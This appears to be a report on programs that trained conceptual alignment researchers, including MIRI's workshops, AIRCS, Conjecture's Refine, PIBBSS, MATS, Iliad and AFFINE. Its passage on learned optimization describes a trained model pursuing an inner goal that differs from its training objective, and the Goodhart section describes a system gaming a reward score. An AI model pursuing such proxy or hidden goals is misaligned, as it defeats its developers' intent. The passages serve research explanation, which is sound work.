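# Programs that tried to train conceptual and theoretical alignment researchers

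## What conceptual alignment research is and why people built programs to teach it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, including systems that may come to outperform people at most tasks. Most people working on it train models, study their internals or test them. A smaller group does conceptual alignment research, which uses mainly argument, definition and mathematics to work out how to frame the problem and its key concepts. A conceptual researcher might ask what it means for a trained network to have a goal, or under what conditions a system would let its operators correct it. Theoretical alignment research is the more mathematical part of this work, in which researchers try to build formal models of learning systems and agents and prove theorems about them. One branch, agent foundations, studies what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealized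 agent, or for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about.

Since about 2012, a handful of organizations have run workshops, incubators, fellowships and courses to try to train people to do this work. Their organizers have disagreed about how long the training takes, who should apply, whether a newcomer needs a mentor, and what the newcomer should have at the end.

Prosaic alignment is research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning. Despite its name, it can be conceptual. Paul Christiano, who coined the term, did mostly conceptual work. He would propose a training scheme on paper and look for a case in which it fails. Conceptual work can be about present-day neural networks or about idealized agents that nobody knows how to build.

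### An example of what such work produces

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, if a school wants pupils who understand physics and admits them on an exam score, the score can become a worse measure of their understanding. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, split the law into four kinds of failure.

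- In the regressional kind, the score is understanding plus luck, so picking the top scorers also picks the lucky ones. Write U = V + X for score, understanding and luck. If V and X are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, then a pupil who scores u has an expected understanding of only u/2.
- In the extremal kind, scores track understanding over the ordinary range and stop doing so at the far end, where a perfect record may belong to someone who memorized the question bank.
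- In the causal kind, the school acts on the score directly. Ten bonus points for everyone raise the marks and leave understanding where it was.
- In the adversarial kind, pupils who know how the school selects get hold of the paper beforehand.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Averaging several exams removes much of the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if a student stole the exam paper. A designer who trains an AI system against a reward score faces the same four possibilities and needs to know which ones a proposed fix addresses.

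Garrabrant did not have to train a model or run an evaluation to arrive at this. An engineer who trains models asks whether a method works on a given system, and an evaluator asks whether a finished system does something dangerous. Both can get at least part of the answer by observing the system's behavior. A proposed definition can't be checked that way, so other researchers have to look for a case it handles badly or find that it changes what they do next, which can take years. The taxonomy did catch on. The organizers of AFFINE mention a talk on it by Abram Demski, a longtime agent foundations researcher, in an account of a month-long theory seminar in 2026.

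### Three obstacles for newcomers

By 2022 the number of people in alignment was growing, but mostly in experimental work. Adam Shimi, who led the epistemology team at the London company Conjecture, offered an explanation in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought no existing approach looked like a full solution, but he expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", wrong in ways that others could build on. He took the history of science to show that hard discoveries tend to come from many partial attempts and seldom from one genius. He concluded that the field needed more people who approached the problem from different starting points. He expected most of that variety to come from conceptual researchers, but they were hard to find, and he named three obstacles.

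He called one of them "built-in ontological commitments". Newcomers mostly learned from established conceptual researchers, and they absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem is along with the vocabulary. A person who has learned to see alignment as, for example, a matter of specifying the right reward will find it hard to start from any other framing.

Another was a set of mistaken beliefs about entry requirements, which Shimi heard from candidates and from people who ran programs. Some thought newcomers had to know all the earlier literature. He answered that the field had more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas were enough. Others thought newcomers had to master mathematics and philosophy, but he thought a lot of good conceptual work used only the basics of either. Others thought they needed a background in machine learning, but he believed people could learn the relevant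 part and work on approaches outside prosaic alignment.

The remaining obstacle was the lack of feedback. Conjecture observed that even established authors got little response on the Alignment Forum, where researchers in the field post their work, and beginners got almost none. The main way to get criticism was to ask another researcher, and a beginner usually knew none. Without criticism, it was hard to stay motivated or keep the work relevant to the core problem. This is probably a bigger problem in conceptual work than elsewhere because, as the Goodhart example shows, an experimenter without colleagues can still get feedback from experiments.

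Shimi argued from what he had seen in the field and gave no count of people who had tried and given up, so his list is only an informed diagnosis. It does contain a real dilemma, because a mentor eases the lack of feedback but, on his account, also passes on inherited assumptions. He thought nearly every program then running had this problem, even AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that he found strongly colored by the views of its designer, Richard Ngo. His remedy was a "generalist mentor", someone who understood the problem well enough to criticize almost any approach and had no agenda of their own to pass on.

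Some other organizers chose close supervision and accepted that participants would inherit their supervisors' assumptions. Others recruited scholars already trained in another discipline's way of thinking. AFFINE's organizers had participants teach one another because they thought that there were too few good mentors and that the mentor relationship discouraged independence.

### Why organizers did not leave the job to universities

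Universities already train researchers, over a longer period and with far more money than any program in this report. Organizers rarely argued against degrees directly, but their writing about how research gets rewarded shows why they built separate programs.

AFFINE's organizers call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on terms in which to state the core problem. Ordinary scientific training presupposes such terms. According to the organizers, status and funding go to legible output, and the only reliable way to produce it quickly in an unsettled field is to accept somebody's framing too early and solve problems inside it. They directed this criticism at funders and other training programs, which expect results within months. It applies only partly to doctorates, because doctoral students have years, though they too face pressure to produce work that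 a committee can recognize.

PIBBSS, an organization that brings scholars from other disciplines into alignment, saw some of this in its own fellows. Several still had academic careers to maintain, and PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives led them to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached critics sooner. Its organizers also thought that useful knowledge about intelligent behavior was scattered across fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, and that work spanning these fields was likely to be neglected because they are so far apart.

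Shimi's objection was more about the structure of the doctorate itself. He described the fellowships of the time as an "accelerated PhD", in which a newcomer works on a question that an established researcher has already chosen. That teaches people to carry out an existing research agenda, but Conjecture wanted people who could start new ones.

In 2026 AFFINE's organizers added another reason. AI systems were becoming good at well-specified problems with a clear check on the answer, such as coding and technical mathematics, but the organizers expected them to do worse where no one had yet found the right question. If they are right, people who can find the question will become the bottleneck, and people who can't do such work themselves will struggle to judge it when a machine does it. This forecast depends on a gap between the two abilities that further progress in AI could close.

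None of this shows that degrees fail to teach the skill, and the programs' own admissions rules suggest that degrees teach a good part of what it requires. After its first summer, PIBBSS became less willing to take people without graduate-level research experience. Iliad, which runs courses and fellowships in the mathematics of alignment, looks mainly for mathematical expertise and expects it to come from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Its bar was once lower. An applicant with undergraduate calculus and probability and some self-taught algebra and analysis was told that this would probably have been enough for the first course. Still, most organizers, with the exception of Shimi and his short list of what one really needs to know, wanted people with university training and meant to add to it.

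### The organizations and their programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the organizations, is a nonprofit that began in 2000 under another name and later became the main center for agent foundations research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in the Berkeley area, has taught workshops on reasoning since 2012 and ran several programs with MIRI. Conjecture is a for-profit alignment company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022. It hosted Shimi's incubator, Refine, and he reviewed the program's aims and results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022).

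PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organization has shortened its name to Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but keeps the old acronym for its fellowship. The fellowship has more than 73 alumni, according to PIBBSS (2026). The organization has also run an eight-week reading group, "Key Phenomena in AI Risk", for people from fields such as philosophy and biology who were interested in conceptual work.

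MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) started in late 2021 as a project of a Stanford student initiative, which is why it used to be called SERI MATS. It connects participants with mentors in alignment, security and governance (MATS, 2025), so conceptual research is only part of its scope. Each participant joins a stream, a group that works under one mentor or on one subject. The program has grown to three fellowships a year.

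Iliad calls itself an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment. It also runs a conference series and is setting up a journal. Iliad's *Announcement* introduced two programs for 2026, a taught course called the Intensive and a mentored Fellowship run with PrincInt. The two organizations had already worked together on a shorter program for mathematicians and physicists (*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, 2025). Iliad (2026) then added three more Fellowship cohorts starting between October and December, explaining that "timelines are short".

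Mateusz Bagiński created AFFINE, the newest of these programs, and runs it with Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer. AFFINE held its first seminar in a country house near Prague and has scheduled a second for January 2027.

The table lists these organizations' main programs in the order they started. For programs that have run several times, the length and cohort size are for the run named.

| Program | Organizer | Dates | Length | Cohort | Intended product |
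|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research workshops and summer fellowships | MIRI, some with CFAR | 2012 to about 2020 | a few days to about three weeks | varied | a hire |
| MATS | MATS | since late 2021 | 12 weeks (summer 2026) | varies by stream | a project with a mentor |
| PIBBSS summer fellowship | PIBBSS | first run June to September 2022 | 12 weeks | 20 fellows, 14 mentors | a project with a mentor |
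| Refine | Conjecture | August to October 2022 | three months | 5 | an original agenda |
| Research Residency | PIBBSS and Iliad | applications until November 2025 | six weeks | – | a project with a mentor, in the form of a research proposal |
| Iliad Intensive | Iliad | first run April 2026 | four weeks | 16, from 40 applicants | a working understanding |
| AFFINE seminar | AFFINE | 28 April to 28 May 2026 | one month | 30 | a working understanding |
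| Iliad Fellowship | Iliad | since June 2026 | 11 to 14 weeks | – | a project with a mentor |
| PIBBSS winter fellowship | PIBBSS | November 2026 to February 2027 | about three months | about 20 | a project with a mentor |

### Four intended products

The last column matters most for judging the programs, because each product calls for different evidence. The column simplifies the organizers' goals, since most wanted several things at once. In 2022, for example, PIBBSS hoped for new insights, new people, links to other fields, and information about whether its approach worked at all.

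A hire is the easiest outcome to observe. MIRI ran its workshops partly to find people it might employ, and an employer knows fairly soon whether it has found one. But a workshop can find good hires without teaching them anything. If a person could already do the work on arrival, the hire is a selection effect, which shows that the organizers chose well but is little evidence of how well they taught.

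In an apprenticeship, a newcomer works on an established researcher's questions under that researcher's guidance and produces a paper, a post or a proposal. It is hard to judge the newcomer's conceptual skill from this work, because the mentor may have done the conceptual part by choosing the question. PIBBSS is a partial exception, since its fellows bring knowledge of their own field that the mentor lacks, and fellow and mentor develop the project together.

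An original research agenda requires much more. An agenda is a connected set of questions, with reasons why answering them would help solve alignment. Refine wanted its participants to have agendas "radically different" from the established ones. Conjecture's examples of the kind of person it had in mind included Christiano and the theorists John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. There are few such people, and three months is a short time to become one. An agenda may also look poor for years before anyone can tell whether it was worth starting.

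A working understanding of the problem is the most modest product and the hardest to check. AFFINE told applicants that they would spend the month learning, explaining and debating, not trying to produce novel research. The Iliad Intensive is also a broad taught introduction to the field. An exam could test some of this, such as whether a participant can prove a theorem about idealized agents, but it would be a weaker test of whether they can now tell a good question from a bad one. Both organizers see understanding as a step towards the other products. Participants who do well in the Intensive can go on to Iliad's Fellowship, and AFFINE hoped to keep about ten of its thirty participants for another year if it found the money.

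Whether a participant counts as a success depends on what the organizers promised to produce. Two of Refine's five participants left the program pursuing their own research ideas. Most fellowships would have considered that a success, but neither participant met Refine's standard, because their ideas were not radically different from established approaches.

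## Short workshops that both taught and recruited: MIRI's programs

MIRI recruited mostly at short events where its staff could watch people work, and it hoped participants would also learn about alignment there. From 2012 on, it tried four kinds: research workshops on open problems, local groups called MIRIx, and two programs run with CFAR, a summer program and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops.

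### Research workshops

Four people attended the first workshop, which lasted a week in November 2012: MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (then at UC Berkeley), and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (both from Google). They worked on a problem about self-trust. Suppose an AI system can replace itself with an improved version, but must first prove that the new version will reason soundly. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, or that a successor using the same rules will reason soundly. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

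Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that an expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because a sentence like "this sentence is false" would then produce a contradiction. The four participants tried to get around this with probabilities. They asked whether a system could at least assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They required that if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1. That is, if the probability the system assigns to a statement lies between two bounds, the system is certain that it does.

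Suppose a sentence L reads "the probability of L is less than 1/2". If P(L) were below 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) must be exactly 1/2. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying within any interval around 1/2, however narrow, but only probability 1/2 to P(L) being below 1/2, which avoids the contradiction. The participants used a fixed-point theorem to prove that probabilities with this property exist for a whole language, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute them.

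MIRI (2013) described this as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system to use in reasoning about itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) credits the paper to the four participants, and MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of 27 events from 2012 to 2018, lists it as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

The second workshop ran for three weeks in April 2013, with eight more people. MIRI planned to have all twelve there for the first nine days and only the original four after that. The best-known result was about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In this version the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will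 cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, suppose S is the statement "both cooperate". If S is provable, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so S is true. That argument is itself a proof of "if S is provable, then S", so by Löb's theorem S is provable and both programs cooperate.

MIRI lists the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* as a product of this workshop and says the participants improved on earlier work by one of them, Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin. He had started on the problem before he arrived, so the paper is better evidence that MIRI gathered capable people than that it trained them.

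Working with others on a hard problem can still matter a great deal. Abram Demski had made little progress for some time on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements when he returned to the problem with seven other people at the July 2013 workshop. They showed that a natural approach fails, because a method that becomes certain, in the limit, of every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test" can as a result push the probability of some true statements of the form "for every number there is another that passes" to zero. Demski, who was not a beginner, got the kind of expert attention that Shimi later found beginners lacked.

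Much of the December 2013 workshop dealt with a related worry. A simplicity prior gives more initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A commenter on *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explained that such a prior may treat a huge number with a short description very differently from an equally huge random one. Suppose 90 percent of a long series of unrelated statements have turned out true. A sensible reasoner would give the next one about the same odds whether its position in the series is easy or hard to describe, but it wasn't clear that a simplicity prior would do this.

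In 2015 MIRI added six introductory workshops of three days each, on decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The same four MIRI researchers attended all six, with five to seven outsiders each time. Each group discussed open problems in one area and began projects together. This was close to individual supervision, but brief, and the projects mostly led to short posts. Vanessa Kosoy, whom Conjecture later cited as an example of an original theorist, attended one of them. After these workshops, MIRI increasingly held separate events for experienced participants and newcomers. In August 2016 it held a workshop only for people who had attended earlier ones, and in March 2017 a weekend for technical people who had not worked much with MIRI.

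### From workshop to job

MIRI openly used its workshops to recruit. When it announced several new staff members after the December 2013 workshop, it told readers who wanted to join them to apply to a workshop. Two of the new researchers had been recruited through workshops. Benja Fallenstein had attended four and contributed to several results. Nate Soares had worked through much of MIRI's recommended course list on his own, then showed at the December workshop that he could contribute, including as a writer. Soares said in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that he was working at Google when he attended, received an offer soon afterwards, and wrote a dozen papers over the following year, half of them as primary author.

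Nearly everyone at the April 2013 workshop came from outside MIRI, and at least five of the eleven outside participants later joined its staff, a high rate for a recruiting program. MIRI lists Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor as its own researchers at later events, and MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Herreshoff.

This is hard for a teacher to interpret, because much of it may be a selection effect. Soares did his studying before the workshop, and MIRI praised the ability he showed when he arrived. Herreshoff had been a co-author since the first workshop, more than four years before MIRI hired him. Fallenstein's case is more promising as evidence of teaching, because she worked on the same problems with the same people over four workshops, but nobody recorded what she could do before them.

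### MIRIx: local groups

Through its MIRIx program, MIRI paid the expenses of people who organized their own workshops. MIRI said it wanted more people to think about AI safety, more candidates for its main workshops, and more people it might hire. A workshop could be as simple as friends meeting to read MIRI papers, talk, write on whiteboards and go out to dinner, or it could be several days of work on one line of research. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or had one join by video. The MIRIx page lists fifteen groups, including ones in Canberra and Zagreb, and marks the program as discontinued as of 2024.

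Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, described one such day at the University of Waterloo. Four people looked at three papers on probability and logic, but spent most of their time reading one by Christiano and discussing whatever they found interesting or confusing. They quickly found that some of them needed to learn the prerequisites. The work drew on first-order logic, computability theory, two kinds of information theory and an area of optimization, and Eisenstat thought logic was the most important of these to learn. *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* recommended four chapters of a textbook, *Computability and Logic*, and an easier book for anyone who found those too hard.

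A few local groups got as far as research. Discussions at a Seattle meeting led to an attempt at a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, and the host then wrote *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*. The post examines the paper from MIRI's first workshop, so the Seattle group was building on a problem from the main series.

Eisenstat's own career went as MIRI had intended. He organized a local group, came to the first introductory workshop in May 2015, and joined the staff in 2017. But MIRI noted that he had studied pure mathematics and done research in mathematical logic at Waterloo, so the local group may have done more to connect him with MIRI than to train him.

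### The summer program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was a more deliberate attempt to teach. CFAR ran the first one for MIRI in July 2015. It lasted three weeks, was free to participants, and would go ahead only if CFAR found at least fourteen good participants. The organizers announced it late, as a last-minute idea. They interviewed applicants, looking for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but set no formal prerequisites. They expected participants with different strengths to teach one another.

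More than 170 people applied for 30 places in the 2018 program, compared with 50 applicants for 20 places the year before, so the acceptance rate fell from two in five to about one in six (MIRI, 2018). The 2018 program, called the AI Summer Fellows Program, ran from 27 June to 14 July. According to *AI Summer Fellows Program*, it offered CFAR's rationality training and practice in technical research alongside MIRI researchers.

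The fifth program ran from 9 to 24 August 2019. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* described an "extended retreat" for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers. Participants would get an overview of CFAR's techniques, a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research with MIRI staff on open questions. CFAR's part was meant to improve how participants thought on any subject, and one stated aim was for them to understand what influences their own reasoning.

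MIRI generally hired its agent foundations researchers from people it had met at events like the summer fellows program. So a fellow could reasonably see the program as a possible route to a job at MIRI, although many participants did not go on to work there.

The most influential paper that might be credited to the program is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They asked what happens if training produces a mesa-optimizer, their term for a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. That goal may differ from the training objective. In their example, developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and it performs the same in training either way. In a new maze with blue doors and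 other red objects, an agent that learned to go to red things would skillfully go to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues called making the learned goal match the training objective "inner alignment", and distinguished it from "outer alignment", which is making the training objective match what people want.

This is the sort of conceptual result the summer program was meant to encourage, but there is no confirmation that the program produced it. Hubinger and colleagues thank fourteen people by name on the title page and don't mention the program. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI is one of the five authors, and MIRI lists another, Vladimir Mikulik, as the contact for its Oxford group. According to MIRI, Evan Hubinger was at a workshop for interns on 20 to 22 July 2018, less than a week after that year's summer program ended. The authors clearly had access to MIRI's researchers while they were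 developing these ideas, but these connections don't establish where the project began.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

From 2018 MIRI also wanted engineers. It described a series of invitation-only workshops with CFAR for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds, and reported that one participant had already joined its staff. This description fits AIRCS, which started in February 2018. A CFAR staff member later said AIRCS ran about nine workshops a year, with around fifteen participants each. The workshops lasted four or five days, and MIRI covered the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them.

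At that pace there were about 135 places a year, many more than MIRI had jobs. MIRI reported in *2018 in review* (2019) that it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, said the organizers hoped that participants would go on to many different careers in AI safety. But when someone suggested in 2021 that CFAR was about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI, Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. By then MIRI had discontinued the research programs it had been hiring for.

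Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory from France, published a detailed account in 2020 of the workshop he attended. He had applied to MIRI in 2019 after Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, encouraged software engineers to apply. Arthur took an online quiz and had two hour-long calls. MIRI then paid him to spend two days on a programming problem and invited him to AIRCS, because it wanted to meet him before deciding on his application.

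About twenty people attended his workshop. A typical activity lasted 70 minutes, followed by a 20-minute break. Instructors taught small groups and repeated each class so that everyone could take it. They kept changing the groups. Participants ranged from a doctoral student working on AI safety to people who had come out of curiosity.

Many of the classes were about how to think. In one technique, double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim on which both their positions depend, so that settling it would change one person's mind. Participants practiced the techniques on an AI question or a personal problem. They also took part in "circles", guided group conversations in which people paid attention to their feelings and tried to put them into words. Arthur didn't understand the purpose of the circles, and another participant asked why they were spending time on them when they had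 only four days and had come to talk about AI.

The AI classes were more like seminars. Shlegeris gave a talk comparing the computation in brains, and in the evolution of life, with the computation available to today's machines. The comparison implied that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human brain, but nobody had done it, so Shlegeris asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. He often asked for their opinions, and for their reasons when they disagreed. This questioning was the closest thing to practice in conceptual research that Arthur described.

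### Learning while under assessment

Arthur found the combination of workshop and job interview very uncomfortable. In the circles, he was supposed to speak openly about his feelings in front of people who might decide whether to hire him. When an instructor asked him to work on a personal problem, his biggest one was that he needed a job. He had to give feedback on the workshop before he knew whether MIRI wanted to continue with him. A MIRI employee told him to treat the event as a chance to meet people and not as an interview. But half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI didn't want to go further with him at that point.

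The assessment also affected what he was willing to say. He thought Shlegeris's argument about computation was badly mistaken, because programs don't work by default and enough computing power doesn't explain how anyone would write a simulation of evolution. He gave a shorter answer in class, partly because he found the longer one hard to put into words and partly because he thought it wouldn't help his chances. He also wanted to ask why MIRI was hiring developers at all, since he still had no idea what he would do there, but he didn't.

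Arthur wasn't convinced that the risk was as high as the staff thought, and he found most of the talks too general for him to say anything concrete about them. When he did raise doubts, a MIRI staff member told him that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks, which he found discouraging. He concluded that this was probably why he didn't get the internship, since people at MIRI seemed to consider such understanding a requirement for alignment work. By the end he still didn't know what a person could actually do about alignment.

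He did learn something from arguing with staff about whether machines as capable as humans were coming. This was shortly after the class on double crux, a technique for finding the source of a disagreement. He doubted that companies would pay for decades of basic research with no prospect of profit, and he thought universities had less and less money for it. He came away seeing clearly that they disagreed because he was far more pessimistic than the staff about the future of research, though he couldn't tell whether the class had helped.

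Shlegeris accepted part of the criticism. "This is indeed awkward and I wish I knew how to do it better," he replied. He thought he had warned Arthur in advance, but Arthur didn't remember that. He explained the decision by saying that before the workshop he had guessed Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, but had thought it worth taking a chance on him. He felt the workshop had confirmed this guess. Salamon wrote that the organizers kept adjusting the format in response to feedback, though slowly.

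Several people corrected Arthur's account of what they had said, and he admitted some errors. His account is therefore more reliable on how the workshop felt to a candidate than on what the staff said. One commenter also thought the hiring question had affected him more than it did most attendees of such events, who usually enjoyed them.

Another commenter, Mark, disagreed with the staff member. He thought Arthur had understood the arguments well and had paid unusually close attention to their details, and he said that he too had left AIRCS confused. But a CFAR staff member pointed out that Mark had actually attended a 2016 experiment in which CFAR added a day on alignment to its regular workshop. His confusion is therefore some evidence about CFAR's earlier teaching, but not a second report on AIRCS.

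### When the subject itself upset people

AIRCS instructors had another reason to be careful. Arthur gathered from the classes that many people panic once they take in the arguments about AI risk. In one activity, Salamon asked participants to list reasons thinking about the subject might be a bad idea, and one answer was that some people would become too frightened to do anything. When Arthur asked why there was no lecture on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, a MIRI researcher told him that the staff didn't want to be the ones to explain to everyone why they were going to die.

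Arthur believed Salamon had made a rule against participants discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked to hear about it. Salamon and Shlegeris both denied this. Salamon said that she usually followed such a practice herself and tried to let people take in a difficult topic at their own pace. She wanted to answer their questions and arguments without worrying too much about which way they would change their minds.

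This caution was considerate, but it hindered anyone who had come to examine the argument. Arthur wanted the case for high risk laid out so he could look for the weak step, and he thought explaining it was the point of being there. The same four-day schedule had to serve both him and people who might find the material distressing. This was harder because the workshop was also an interview, so candidates who were upset or unconvinced had a reason to hide it.

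### How far a filter can teach

Assessing students is a bigger problem in conceptual research than in most teaching because there is often no agreed answer. A teacher and student can check a disputed step in a proof, but when a candidate disputes how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, the assessor has mainly their own judgment to go on and may mistake a good objection for a failure to understand. An organization that selects on this basis will tend to hire people who share its assumptions. Shimi had worried that newcomers pick up these assumptions from their mentors, but recruitment can produce the same result without any teaching.

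The research workshops were better at combining teaching with recruiting. Participants worked on a problem that nobody in the room had solved, so MIRI could judge them by what they contributed while they got practice and expert criticism. Strong candidates could also come back, which helped. Fallenstein attended four workshops, whereas Arthur had four days, with much of that time spent on general thinking skills, and was still learning what the field was about when MIRI made its decision.

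But this way of combining teaching with hiring depended on participants who could join in almost at once, and it worked best with those who needed the least teaching. Some members of the Waterloo group needed a logic textbook before they could follow the papers, and a week-long research workshop would have been of little use to them.

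## An incubator for original research agendas: Refine

In April 2022, Adam Shimi announced Refine, a paid three-month program at Conjecture in London for people who hoped to become independent conceptual researchers. Shimi wanted people who would find their own problems, whereas MIRI had brought people together to work on problems it had already chosen. Five people took part from August to October 2022, and there was no second cohort.

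### Why Shimi wanted new agendas

Shimi thought that the evidence needed to solve alignment is scattered, and that people differ in which pieces they notice. He called these differences "shapes of mind". A safety engineer and an economist, for example, would probably worry about different things in the same AI system. On this view, ten researchers who learned the problem from one mentor will tend to notice the same pieces, so an eleventh adds little. Someone with a different framing may add more, even if that framing is wrong.

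The existing fellowships, which Shimi had likened to accelerated PhDs, weren't designed to produce such people. He later added a practical reason for starting Refine. When he conceived of it, he knew of no program that people outside America could join in person, and none that spent much time on conceptual alignment.

Shimi modeled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator, which give founders money and advice but let them choose what company to build. Refine was to do the same for "research bets", his name for ideas promising enough to try out for a few months. He hoped each participant would leave with a bet that deserved funding for about another six months.

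Researchers can easily be original by working on something irrelevant to alignment. Most of Refine's design therefore follows from the need to let participants think differently while repeatedly bringing them back to the central problem.

### Whom he looked for

Shimi thought the researchers he admired, such as Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy, all keep pursuing a question while they are still confused about it, and don't hide the confusion by writing down a formal model too early. He described this trait with a phrase from the investor Paul Graham, who wanted startup founders to be "relentlessly resourceful". Graham argued that persistence isn't enough when the difficulties are new, because a founder has to keep trying different things.

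Shimi also wanted people who were curious about subjects that alignment researchers seldom discuss. He retold a story about a juggler who took his tricks from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine. Other jugglers copied the moves but couldn't make them look right, because they couldn't copy the sources of his ideas. For a similar reason, Shimi had mixed feelings about applicants who already knew the field. Their knowledge would help them start but might also limit what made sense to them.

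He chose Paul Bricman, Chin Ze Shen, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

### How the three months worked

The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for the cohort. Participants got travel, housing and a stipend that Shimi had advertised as about $3,000 a month after tax. The plan was to start in France, for administrative reasons, and then move to Conjecture's London office. Participants didn't have to work on Conjecture's research or stay with the company afterwards. Shimi said he hoped they would make research bets he would never have thought of, rather than develop his ideas.

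Before the program, participants had a reading group on different views of alignment. The first two weeks were for reading and debate about the history and philosophy of science and about what makes alignment hard to study. The other ten weeks were for developing ideas, in a loop:

1. A participant came up with an idea and explored it.
2. Shimi and the participant discussed what the idea assumed, where it failed, and what was worth keeping even if it was wrong.
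3. If they saw no good way to extend the idea, or decided it was irrelevant or not a priority, the participant wrote it up and started on another.
4. If the discussion had opened up new questions, the participant went back to the first step with those.

Writing up abandoned ideas fitted Shimi's belief that a field can build on mistakes, but only if other people can read about them.

Unlike MATS participants, Refine's participants had no assigned mentors. Shimi filled the generalist mentor role he had proposed and gave feedback on every project. This saved the few established theorists time, but it made all five participants depend on the same person. As a generalist, Shimi had no agenda to recruit for, but he still had opinions about how to think. He later reported that much of the discussion was about two frameworks he favored, Unbounded Atomic Optimization and Epistemological Vigilance,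 and he described his contribution to training as "my own idiosyncratic ideas".

Shimi had also considered the problem that made Arthur uncomfortable at AIRCS, where his teachers were also deciding whether to hire him. Shimi thought constant judgment wears people down, especially those whose work may show no result for years. He still needed some assessment, so he confined it to admissions and the review after the program, and meant only to help participants while the program was running. Five established researchers, Steve Byrnes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth, agreed to look at the work of at least some participants at the end and say whether it excited them.

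### Writing in public

Refine held three writing days, when participants tried to finish a post for the Alignment Forum. The first came in mid-August, after a week of reading and exercises. All five participants published something around that date, and friends of the program and members of Shimi's team wrote posts too. The second came a week later and produced fewer posts. Shimi wrote in *Refine's Second Blog Post Day* (2022) that it had still gone well, because even the people who didn't finish a post had done interesting research or reading while trying.

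By the third writing day, in September, he was mainly pushing participants to produce and improve ideas, and cared less whether outsiders could follow them. He explained in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022) that the day was meant to make them seek some feedback anyway, and that October would focus more on clarity. Four participants wrote a post. The fifth, by elimination Linsefors, was trying out a role supporting other people's research.

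Chin's post for the first writing day is the most detailed account of what a participant learned. Chin had worked as an engineer in oil and gas, read the standard books on AI risk, and taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. After a week at Refine, Chin concluded that none of this had conveyed the central problem. Safety engineers in oil and gas list the specific ways a process can fail, estimate how likely each one is, and take steps to prevent them. Chin had looked for similar failures in AI, and a machine killing everyone had seemed like one unlikely possibility among countless others.

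Chin found it helpful to talk to people and to picture the AI as an agent that wants something and tries very hard to get it. Such an agent might remove humans because they were in its way, without malice or any special bad luck. Chin knew that researchers warn against imagining AI systems as people, but needed to do it to see the point. At the end of the post, Chin is "still highly uncertain" of having understood the problem.

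This is good evidence that conversation helped Chin grasp the basic worry after a course and several books had not. It is also evidence of how far Chin still had to go, since someone who grasps that worry in mid-August is unlikely to have a new agenda by the end of October. But Chin's engineering background was useful. A week later, Chin published a post asking what would happen if researchers treated AI safety as an engineering safety problem, which was the sort of outside perspective Shimi had hoped for.

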